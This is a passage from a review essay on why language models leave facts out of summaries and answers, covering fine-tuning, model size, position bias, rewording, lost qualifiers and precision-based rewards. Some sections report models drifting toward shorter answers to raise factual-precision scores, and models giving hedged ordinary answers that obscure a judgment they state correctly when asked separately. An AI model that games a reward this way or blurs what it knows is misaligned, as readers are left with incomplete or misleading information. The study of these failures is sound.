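The factuality score also measures agreement with one veterinarian's answer, not just omissions. A correct fact that the veterinarian didn't mention lowers precision, and an error in the veterinarian's answer can lower the score of a correct one. Combining precision and recall can also hide a loss of content. Suppose fine-tuning shortens an answer so that its precision rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while its recall falls from 0.65 to 0.50. The F1 score falls only from 0.57 to 0.55. Kim and colleagues report precision and recall separately only for the untuned models, so the share of the later decline that came from omissions is unknown, though it was probably substantial, since the answers they reviewed had become shorter and covered less.

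Factuality could also improve while ROUGE got worse. When Kim and colleagues gave the 18 untuned models relevant passages from a veterinary reference book, factuality on text questions rose for 12 models, but ROUGE fell for 12. A developer who relied on ROUGE would often have chosen fine-tuning and rejected the reference passages.

### Shrinking to the length of the examples

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured how closely the length of a model's answers follows the length of its training examples. They fine-tuned three models of about 4 billion parameters each on sets of 9,600 question-answer pairs. The pairs stated facts from technical documents about energy and engineering, or from recent biomedical articles. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the models' own answers to general instructions had averaged about 340.

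After fine-tuning, the models gave short answers to everything. The median response shrank from 190 words to 20 on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, and from 242 words to 42 on a set of mathematics problems. One prompt asked for a letter, all in lowercase, asking a friend to go and vote. The original model wrote 155 words. The fine-tuned model wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." That sentence is fluent and conveys the request, but it isn't a letter and it starts with a capital.

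Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on the four tests that require written answers, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU from the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, so the model did not have to write anything. The fine-tuned models seem to have kept most of their knowledge but written less of it down. If so, a model can leave out a fact that it would choose correctly from a list.

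Shorter answers do not fully explain the models' lower scores. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers shrank the most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.84 on three of the tests. But on IFEval, the models failed far more often on instructions about structure or specific content than on instructions about length. With one alternative training method, the mathematics solutions stayed at their original length, but the score still fell by 4.3 points.

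In the method that Shi and colleagues recommend, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, a second loss penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities on those answers. This kept the median answer length within 15% of the original on three tests and cut the average drop across all five tests from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. The share of new questions they answered correctly rose by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 15.2.

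So ordinary fine-tuning did teach content, and small models could learn it without becoming terse. The terseness came from training only on short answers. *InstructReplay* did not count omissions in summaries, and answers of 30 tokens are an extreme case. The PetQA references averaged about 120 tokens, so they may have shortened outputs less.

Fine-tuning can even make outputs more complete. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, fine-tuned four sizes of the model Qwen2.5 to write summaries. ROUGE and BERTScore rose at every size. GPT-4o compared the summaries with references and rated their completeness from 1 to 5:

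| Parameters | Completeness before | Completeness after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.57 | 2.54 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.22 | 3.15 |
| 3 billion | 3.30 | 3.52 |
| 7 billion | 3.30 | 3.79 |

The two smaller models changed little, and the two larger ones improved. A summarizer is given the source text, so good examples can teach it which facts to select. In PetQA, the fine-tuned models had to supply the facts from memory. That may be why the results differ, although the two studies also used different models, languages and judges.

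The overlap metrics did not reflect the difference in completeness between the larger models. After fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models had the same ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore to two decimal places, although their completeness ratings differed by 0.27.

### Evidence that larger models are more complete

The *TrueBrief* ratings suggest that size matters, at least among very small models. In PetQA, factuality and helpfulness also generally rose with size within a model family, while ROUGE and BERTScore showed no consistent pattern. There were exceptions, such as Gemma 2, whose 9-billion-parameter version scored higher on factuality than its 27-billion-parameter version (0.518 versus 0.489).

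Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, measured completeness more directly. They collected 1,096 questions that people had asked chatbots or posted on Reddit, and compiled a list of reference facts for each. The table gives the recall of those facts for three families of models, in percent:

| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | All questions | Reddit questions only |
|---|---|---|
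| Mistral: 7, 24, 123 | 36.0, 43.5, 46.6 | 12.8, 17.5, 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1: 8, 70, 405 | 37.3, 40.2, 46.1 | 12.7, 14.4, 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5: 8, 32, 72 | 40.3, 44.1, 44.6 | 13.5, 16.9, 16.3 |

Over all questions, recall rose with size in every family. But for the 649 chatbot questions, the reference facts came from the answers of four large models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 itself. People wrote the reference answers for the 447 Reddit questions, and on those the middle-sized model had the highest recall in all three families. Part of the largest models' overall lead may therefore come from their resemblance to the models that supplied the facts. The smallest model came last in every family on both measures, so its low ranking does not depend on who wrote the references.

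Comparisons between model families are less clear. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the same overall recall as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, about 40%. Large models can also give accurate answers that contain very little information. When a user asked why English was not the official language of the United States even though official documents are in English, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 confirmed that the country had no official language at the federal level but gave no reason. Its answer had 100% precision and 34% recall.

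### Evidence against blaming size

Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, had six models summarize the Russian-language records of 30 patients who had undergone abdominal CT scans. Groups of three radiologists agreed on a score for each summary. The average scores, out of 5, did not follow size:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Completeness | Freedom from redundancy | Grammar and terminology |
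|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 3.93 | 3.20 | 4.33 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 4.70 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 4.43 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 2.57 | 3.17 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 2.30 | 3.17 | 3.63 |

The smallest model scored highest for completeness, but this is weak evidence that it chose facts better than the 70-billion-parameter model. Its summaries contained more irrelevant material, and a summary that includes more of the record will usually contain more of the important findings. The 70-billion and 32-billion models also ran in a compressed form that saves memory but can reduce quality. With only 30 records, a difference of 0.23 points could be due to chance. The scores are better evidence that good language is a poor sign of completeness. Qwen3 had the third-highest score for grammar and terminology, yet the radiologists found that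 its summaries left out much of what they needed.

A 2026 study posted on an online forum compared two older news summarizers. BART-large-cnn has 406 million parameters, and DistilBART-cnn-6-6 is a distilled version with 230 million. On 1,000 articles, the smaller model had a slightly lower ROUGE-L (0.232 versus 0.240) but scored higher on a measure called the Coverage Ratio for all six kinds of content tested: people, places, money, dates, numbers and negation. The gap was widest for money (0.293 versus 0.210).

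Despite its name, the Coverage Ratio is not the share of facts that a summary keeps. Let *X* be 1 if an article mentions money and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* record the same for the summary. Then:

Coverage Ratio = *I*(*X*; *Y*)/*H*(*X*)

The entropy *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen article mentions money. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount by which the summary reduces that uncertainty. The ratio *I*(*X*; *Y*)/*H*(*X*) is 1 if the summaries reveal exactly which articles mention money, and 0 if they provide no information about it.

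Suppose a model mentions money in half of its summaries of articles that mention it, and never in summaries of articles that don't. Its recall is 50%. If half of all the articles mention money, its Coverage Ratio is 0.31, but if 95% of them do, the ratio is only 0.17. The ratio also doesn't measure how many details a summary keeps, so a summary with one price out of five counts the same as one with all five.

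Comparing the two summarizers' ratios is still reasonable because both worked on the same articles. DistilBART probably mentioned these kinds of content more reliably. The study's proposed explanation is that DistilBART copies more from the article while BART paraphrases more. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a separate measure of copying. Two models are too few to show that small models preserve more in general, but DistilBART seems to preserve more than the larger BART despite its lower ROUGE score.

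The author also tried adding instructions to the input. Telling BART to preserve numbers raised its ratio for numbers, but gains for one kind of content tended to come with losses for others, and the total barely changed. The author concluded that prompts shift a fixed capacity between kinds of fact. No prompt significantly improved the ratio for negation, as in "must not take aspirin". However, neither model was trained to follow instructions, so current chat models may respond differently.

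*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on 2,000 news articles and concluded that the best ones could replace large models for summarizing news on phones and personal computers. On 500 BBC articles, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a BERTScore of 75.0 out of 100, compared with 76.1 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A hallucination detector classified 95.6% of the smaller model's summaries and 95.8% of the larger model's as consistent with the articles. Both models wrote about 70 words per summary.

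BERTScore, consistency and length were the study's only automatic measures, and none counts missing facts. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters wrote the references, so omitting a fact that the references also omitted didn't lower a small model's score. Pegasus, an older summarizer that often copies sentences, reached 99.9% consistency, but Xu and colleagues note that it sometimes missed key information.

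BERTScore fell only slightly when content was missing. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 summarized a football match between Manchester City and Manchester United without giving the final score, and its summary had a BERTScore of 66.6. The summary from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 included the 3–1 result and scored 70.1. The summaries also differed in other ways, so the missing result explains at most part of the gap.

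Xu and colleagues also asked six people to rate how relevant the summaries of 20 articles were. The ratings put five small models in the same order as BERTScore did, which supports using BERTScore to separate good small models from bad ones. But the six people did not rate any summaries by the 70-billion-parameter models, so the comparison with large models relied only on automatic measures. The raters could not have noticed any facts that the large models included and the small models left out.

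## How a model comes to leave facts out

Suppose a hospital record contains 40 facts, its summary has room for eight, and the reader needs eight particular ones. A random choice would keep 1.6 of those on average (8 × 8/40), so whether the summary includes what the reader needs depends heavily on how the model ranks the facts. The model can still lose a fact it ranked high enough to include, when it rewords that fact or has to handle several others in the same answer.

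### Length limits

A length limit can come from the user's instructions, the developer's settings or fine-tuning on short answers. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) used such limits to find out which facts models drop first. Thirteen models summarized trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. For each kind of text, the researchers compiled questions that summaries tend to answer, such as which condition a trial treated. They then split each full answer into single claims and measured the share of those claims that the summary supported.

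In summaries of clinical trials, the focus of the study and the condition treated scored well even at 10 words. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mostly at 100 words or more. The abstracts averaged only 290 words, so a 200-word summary needed few cuts. Even so, GPT-4o's 200-word summaries supported only 81% of the claims on average, and Llama 3.1's, which were about as long, supported 71%.

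Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, tested how many details fit into a fixed length. GPT-4 wrote a deliberately vague summary of a news article and then rewrote it four times. Each rewrite had to add one to three missing entities, such as people, places or organizations, without making the summary longer. They called the method Chain of Density. For 100 articles, the averages were:

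| Summary | Tokens | Entities | First-place votes | Coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 8.3% | 4.96 |
| Version 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 30.8% | 4.92 |
| Version 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 23.0% | 4.84 |
| Version 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 22.5% | 4.75 |
| Version 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 15.5% | 4.61 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 70 | 8.5 | – | – |
| Human reference | 60 | 8.8 | – | – |

The fifth version contained 42% more entities than GPT-4's ordinary summaries at almost the same length. The same model wrote both, so the length limit alone does not explain why the ordinary summaries omitted those details.

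Packing in more details made the text harder to read. One summary of a cyberattack on the broadcaster TV5Monde squeezed the attack and the director who confirmed it into a single clumsy phrase. Four of the paper's own authors voted on the versions and often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, 61% of their votes went to the third version or a later one, so a fairly dense summary can be readable.

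Counting entities is also a crude way to count facts. "Must take aspirin" and "must not take aspirin" contain the same entity. A rewrite that added a director's name would count as an improvement even if it left out a warning.

### Where the ranking comes from

Before large language models, developers usually trained summarizers on human-written summaries, many of which covered news articles. News articles tend to open with the main facts, so a system could do well by choosing early sentences. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which a system that used only the position of each sentence reached a ROUGE-1 score of 40.08. The full model, which also used the words, scored 41.31. Choosing by position works well for news, but it could omit the ban on aspirin from a summary of the warfarin note, where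 the ban comes last.

Large language models also favor the beginning of a text, even where the people who wrote the reference summaries did not. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested six models on ten datasets, tracing pairs of neighboring words in the summaries back to the source. The reference summaries for Reddit posts and for a set of BBC articles showed no preference for the beginning, but most of the models drew heavily on the first fifth of these texts.

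Flan-UL2 was the exception on the BBC articles and closely matched the references. Ravaut and colleagues attribute this to its instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, and note that common instruction-tuning collections include this BBC dataset. This suggests that models learn what to select from the summaries they train on, but nobody retrained a model on different references to check. Models without instruction tuning showed an even stronger position bias, so the tuning examples can't be the only source of that bias.

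Models also rank facts differently from experts. *Behavioral Analysis* asked 18 experts to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. All three physicians gave significant statistical results a 5, but the summaries treated them as if they were worth about 2.5. For astrophysics papers, the summaries treated the broader context of the study as a 4.6, while experts rated it 2.4. The model whose choices best matched the experts' ratings had an average correlation of 0.35 with them, compared with 0.22 for choosing sentences at random.

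The experts also disagreed, which limits how well any model could match them. The physicians' ratings correlated at 0.46 with one another and the astrophysicists' at only 0.16. People may also rate a fact as important and then leave it out of their summaries.

A model's ratings of importance are not a reliable guide to what its summaries include. When the researchers asked for a rating, the statistical results got a 4, well above their priority in the summaries. Across models, the correlation between stated and actual priorities never exceeded 0.56. Rerunning the model doesn't help much either, because the priorities were almost identical across five runs (a correlation of 0.98). The study recommends stating the reader's priorities in the prompt or training the model on them. Lin and colleagues take the second approach for hospital records, using clinicians' summaries to train their system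 on what is important.

### Facts in the middle of a long source

A fact's position in a long source can also affect whether a summary includes it. Ravaut and colleagues looked only at the text that fit into each model's input and found that summaries drew most on its first and last tenths. That pattern alone doesn't prove that models neglect the middle, since writers often put their main points at the beginning and end.

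In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) studied how a document's position in the input affects errors in the summary. Six models summarized 100 examples from each of five datasets. Each example had five documents or sections, or ten in one dataset. For a sixth dataset, with 100 documents per example, Wan and colleagues used existing summaries from three models. They matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it, using a smaller model, MiniCheck, to compare the sentence with every document. On four datasets, sentences about the middle documents were generally less faithful than those about the first or last.

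These scores measure unsupported content, so leaving out the third document entirely would not lower them. Wan and colleagues also measured coverage, meaning how much of the summary each document supported. Coverage was usually highest for the opening documents, or for those at both ends. But a document may support few summary sentences because it contains few important facts, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the summary left out a key fact.

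To test the effect of position directly, they rearranged the documents so that the ones most similar to the reference came first, in the middle or last. GPT-4o's faithfulness scores, in percent, were:

| Source documents | Important ones first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Abstracts of related papers | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sections of general scientific papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
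| Sections of medical papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Only the order of the documents changed, so order probably caused the larger differences. The middle was the worst place for the important documents in only two of the five datasets, and in two others it was the best by a small margin. The effect was clearest in the sets of 100 documents, where moving the important ones from first to last raised the score by 21.9 points. The experiment did not measure missing facts, so it doesn't prove that position causes omissions.

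Position seems to matter less in newer models. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) tested Grok-4, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 and concluded that newer generations have largely overcome the weakness with information in the middle of the input. Long inputs still lowered accuracy, which fell to about 50–53% on a depression-detection task once the input passed roughly 70,000 tokens, although GPT-5's precision stayed at 95%. If GPT-5's accuracy fell that far too, nearly all of its errors were missed cases of depression, because false alarms could make up at most 5% of everything it classified.

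*SCOUT* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and other recent models almost always find a single fact planted in a long text. It also cites benchmarks on which models fail to combine evidence from across a document. Summarizing is closer to the second task, and the model isn't given a question that specifies which fact to find.

Prompts have only partly helped. Telling GPT-4o to pay special attention to the middle articles made its statements about the middle document more faithful in two of the five datasets Wan and colleagues tested. Summarizing each document separately and then merging the summaries lowered faithfulness in all five. Ravaut and colleagues had found merging promising, especially for scientific papers, but they used older models and different measures.

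### Rewording

After selecting a fact, a model has to put it into words, and *FEQA* reported in 2020 that summaries with less copying contained more errors. Crowd workers judged sentences that five older summarizers had not copied exactly from the source. The best system, BERTSum, scored 95% for faithfulness on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where reference summaries often reuse the source's words. It scored 61% on BBC articles, where reference summaries are single sentences in mostly new words. The share of three-word sequences that did not occur in the source was 39% for CNN and the Daily Mail and 98% for the BBC.

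That comparison can't isolate the effect of rewording because the articles and training references also differed. Within the CNN and Daily Mail set, BERTSum reworded more than an earlier system, PGC, whose sentences had only 13% new sequences, but BERTSum was still more faithful (95% versus 70%).

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, ran a more controlled test. They had the same trained BART model summarize the same articles several times and changed only how strongly the system discouraged copying. For every run of *L* words copied from the source, it multiplied the summary's probability by:

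2^(−*L*²/*h*²)

With *h* = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight divides it by 16. A smaller *h* forces more rewording. Human judges then checked one randomly chosen sentence from each summary. The table gives the degree of rewording and the share of sentences judged factual, both in percent:

| Setting | CNN and Daily Mail: rewording | Factual | Multi-News: rewording | Factual |
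|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded | 9.7 | 94.8 | 26.8 | 82.2 |
| No adjustment | 17.6 | 91.2 | 37.0 | 73.5 |
| *h* = 4 | 43.5 | 87.0 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| *h* = 2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 53.5 |

This is good causal evidence that forcing BART to reword made errors more likely. A model that rewords without being forced might make fewer errors, since the penalty pushed BART toward wording to which it assigned lower probability. Factuality also depended on the training data. At 50% rewording, Dreyer and colleagues estimated that 84.4% of sentences would be factual for the model trained on CNN and Daily Mail, compared with 68.9% for the model trained on Multi-News.

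Better methods can reduce this trade-off. Ladhak and colleagues trained a selector to find the most faithful and most reworded summary of each document. On two datasets, the selected summaries were more faithful and more reworded than the baseline's. The Chain of Density summaries were more reworded than the human references, and GPT-4 rated how well the source supported them between 4.96 and 5.00 out of 5, though GPT-4 had also written them. All of these experiments measured errors rather than omissions.

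### Lost qualifiers

A rewritten sentence can omit facts without stating anything plainly false by dropping the words that limit a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The abstract reported that two weekly doses improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the doses, the time limit, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

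They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. A conclusion counted as broad if it did any of the following:

- It described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

A summary counted as overgeneralized if it had a broad conclusion and the original had none. A change from past to present tense was enough. One summary changed a finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to the statement that it "does not significantly increase" them, although few readers would say a key fact was missing. The results are therefore better evidence of widened claims than of omissions.

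For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', though the difference in frequency was smaller. If half of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that 83% of the models' summaries had one. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

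Asking for accuracy made most models worse. One prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many more broad conclusions there were in the summaries of 100 medical abstracts than in the abstracts themselves:

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

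Because Peters and Chin-Yee varied the prompt while keeping the abstracts the same, the wording of the prompt probably caused the change. They attribute the general tendency to human raters rewarding confident and widely applicable answers during training, but this explanation remains untested. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

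Newer models were not consistently better. ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized more than their predecessors, while summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Instructing models to report results in the past tense might help, as Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but it would not restore a missing dose or time limit.

### Several facts in one answer

A model can also get a fact right when asked about it alone but fail to give it in a longer answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this with a benchmark called SLAQ. They took 600 topics from Wikipedia and wrote five questions about each with the help of a language model. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered every question from memory twice, once alone and once in a query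 that combined all five.

For 73–78% of the facts, the answers to the separate and combined questions were either both right or both wrong, and for most models they were more often both wrong. For the rest, the answer to the separate question was usually the correct one. Since the model and the fact stayed the same, combining the questions evidently caused some of the errors. The scores don't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones, but the reader doesn't get the fact in either case.

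Accuracy in the combined answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. If the later questions were harder, that could explain part of the drop. Correct answers also came in runs. After four correct facts, the chance of getting the fifth right was 57%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, but a model that knows a topic well would produce the same pattern even if no answer influenced the next.

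They also switched off components of four small models one at a time to see which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, its two answers relied on more similar components than when it got the fact right in only one. A classifier using this similarity could predict which group a fact belonged to about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not repair any wrong answers by changing the components.

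In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current frontier models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers that the models could not find in their searches, so the right answer was no. When asked separately for a yes or no, GPT-6-Astra correctly answered no for 98% of the questions, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. Most of the others mentioned that the question was open but obscured this by describing earlier work as having mostly answered it.

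These answers also left out the limitations of the papers they cited. Of 43 claims that a paper fully or almost answered the question, 34 were wrong. When the same models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

Zyskind traced part of the problem to similar work in the model's material. On another set of open questions, he replaced only the most similar paper with one that shared only its topic, and the share of answers that hedged about whether the question was open fell from 61% to 33%. More capable models did not hedge less. Across 22 models, capability correlated at 0.81 with the gap between separate judgments and ordinary answers.

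Changing how the model produced the answer helped far more than changing the instructions. When all six systems received the same papers, 52% of their ordinary answers stated plainly that the question was open. Asking them to begin with their judgment raised the share only to 63%, because the description of earlier work that followed still made the point unclear. Zyskind then filled a fixed template with each model's separate judgment and its separate checks of the papers, which raised the share to 92%.

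## Why rewarding accuracy alone can shorten answers

A model may also leave facts out because its training rewarded accuracy. If a false claim lowers the reward and a missing fact does not, the model can increase its reward by making fewer claims. The strength of this effect depends on how the reward is calculated.

### Factual precision

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed the best-known way of measuring factual precision in long answers. A language model splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A person or a second model then checks each statement against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. If the source supports *S* of the *T* statements:

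precision = *S*/*T*

A system's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers. Prompts that it declines don't count.

The formula gives every statement the same weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025) also lists. Summary A of the warfarin note scores 100% even though it omits the ban on aspirin. Min and colleagues show a real example, a short biography of Mary I of England. It is accurate, but it explains how she lost her place in the line of succession and not how she regained it and became queen.

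Two systems with the same precision can give the reader very different amounts of information. When Min and colleagues had older models write biographies of 500 people, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both had a precision of about 40%. But Alpaca's answers averaged 17 claims, about seven true and ten false, while Vicuna's averaged 46, about 18 true and 27 false. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of declined prompts alongside the score.

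They also found that facts late in an answer were less accurate than those near the beginning, so a model that stops sooner will tend to score higher without having learned anything.

The FActScore software includes a length penalty that the formula in the paper lacks. By default, it multiplies the score of any answer with fewer than 10 facts by:

e^(1 − 10/*T*)

A perfect answer with five facts then scores 0.37, and Summary A's score falls from 1 to 0.02. Summary B's score falls by the same amount, even though it includes the ban, because it is just as short. The penalty discourages very short answers but doesn't distinguish complete ones from incomplete ones.

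### F1@K

Another score, F1@K, combines precision with a rough measure of how much an answer says. Researchers choose a number *K* of true claims that a full answer should contain, often the median number of claims in a set of answers. Then:

- recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1)
- F1@K = the harmonic mean of precision and this recall

With *K* = 20, three answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
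|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all true | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 20 claims, 18 of them true | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 trivial claims, all true | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision alone ranks the five-claim answer above the one with 18 true claims, and F1@K reverses that order. But F1@K counts true claims whether or not the reader needed them, so the trivial answer gets a perfect score. Summaries A and B each have two true claims and no false ones, so they get the same F1@K for any *K*.

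F1@K can also encourage guessing. As long as *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being true is more than half the current F1@K. For the five-claim answer, a 21% chance would be enough, so a model trained on F1@K has a reason to include claims that are probably false. Under precision alone, a new claim raises the expected score only if its probability of being true is higher than the answer's current precision, so a model can have a reason to leave out a fact of which it is 85% sure.

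Changing the set of models used to calculate *K* can also shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026). That is more than most of the differences between the training methods compared in the paper.

### How selecting for precision favors short answers

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can more easily state one correct fact than 50 facts without a mistake. If every claim has an 80% chance of being true, short and long answers both average 80% precision, but short answers vary more. An answer with two such claims is entirely correct 64% of the time, while an answer with 20 is entirely correct only about 1% of the time. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the most precise one will therefore tend to keep a short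 one.

For one of their baselines, Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts, then fine-tuned the model on the most precise ones. Across six benchmarks, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The model also learned to write out its reasoning before answering, so the selection of short answers may not explain the whole drop.

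Automatic checking can add to the problem, because the checker counts a true claim as false when it finds no evidence for it. In the reproduction, two authors labeled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training a model against such a checker also discourages it from stating true facts that are hard to look up.

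### Training only on what the model knows

Another approach is to change the training examples rather than the reward. Fine-tuning a model on example answers that contain facts it never learned may teach it to guess. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested ways of removing such facts.

Recall Rewrite splits each example answer into claims. For each factual claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the model in training answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if the model gives a matching answer to at least two questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. The stronger model then rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. An earlier method, UNIT-cut, removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability.

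Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 3,468 examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people:

| Training examples | Refusals | True claims in total | Share of claims that were true | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite made the answers more reliable, but it halved the number of true claims. Its FActScore of 76.4 is misleading because this version of the score counts a refusal as fully supported, so the 252 refusals contribute about 50 of those points.

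Most of the lost content came from those refusals. In the biographies the model did write, the average number of claims fell from about 28 to 18, but the number of true claims stayed at about ten. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily trained model had made things up, so the remaining people were probably easier to write about. On a second benchmark of 500 people, places and other subjects, the number of true claims per answer fell from about 16 to 14.

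UNIT-cut removed about a third of the false claims in the biographies and left the number of true claims nearly unchanged. Stricter filtering made the output more reliable but less informative, while milder filtering improved precision without that loss of information.

In a more controlled experiment, Becker and colleagues changed only which factual claims they kept in the training examples. The prompts and the numbers of answers and refusals stayed the same. When they kept only unknown claims, 39.1% of the claims in the model's biographies were true (3,680 claims). With equal numbers of known and unknown claims, 39.5% were true (4,268 claims), and with only known claims, 51.8% were true (2,679 claims). The model trained only on known claims refused 214 times, compared with 13 and 4 for the others. Copying short examples explained the lower output in *InstructReplay*, but it can't explain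 this model's lower output, because its training examples were the longest of the three sets.

### Five methods under the same conditions

Developers of factuality training methods usually report gains using their own benchmarks, models and metrics. Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods on Llama 3.1 8B and compared them on the same prompts. The table shows results for 490 biographies. The last three columns exclude claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the person.

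| Method | Claims per answer | True, relevant claims | Precision | F1@K (*K* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.6 | 10.6 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 9.7 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 10.4 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 10.0 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 9.0 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH had the highest precision but by far the lowest F1@K. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the original model. A reader who looked only at precision would choose FAITH, even though it was the only method that had nearly stopped writing biographies.

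FAITH first fine-tunes the model on short answers to quiz questions, and the biographies had already shrunk to three words by the end of that stage, so the reward for accuracy was not the main cause. The precision figure also depends on how researchers treat answers with no checkable claims. On a second set of prompts, FAITH's precision was 0.10 when Amatya and colleagues scored these answers as zero and 0.78 when they excluded them.

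The other four methods had little effect. FLAME reduced the number of claims in the answers by about 15% and raised precision by 0.011, a gain that was not statistically significant. FactGRPO raised F1@K by 0.017, which was significant but small. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, with less compute than the original papers used, so the methods may do better at full scale.

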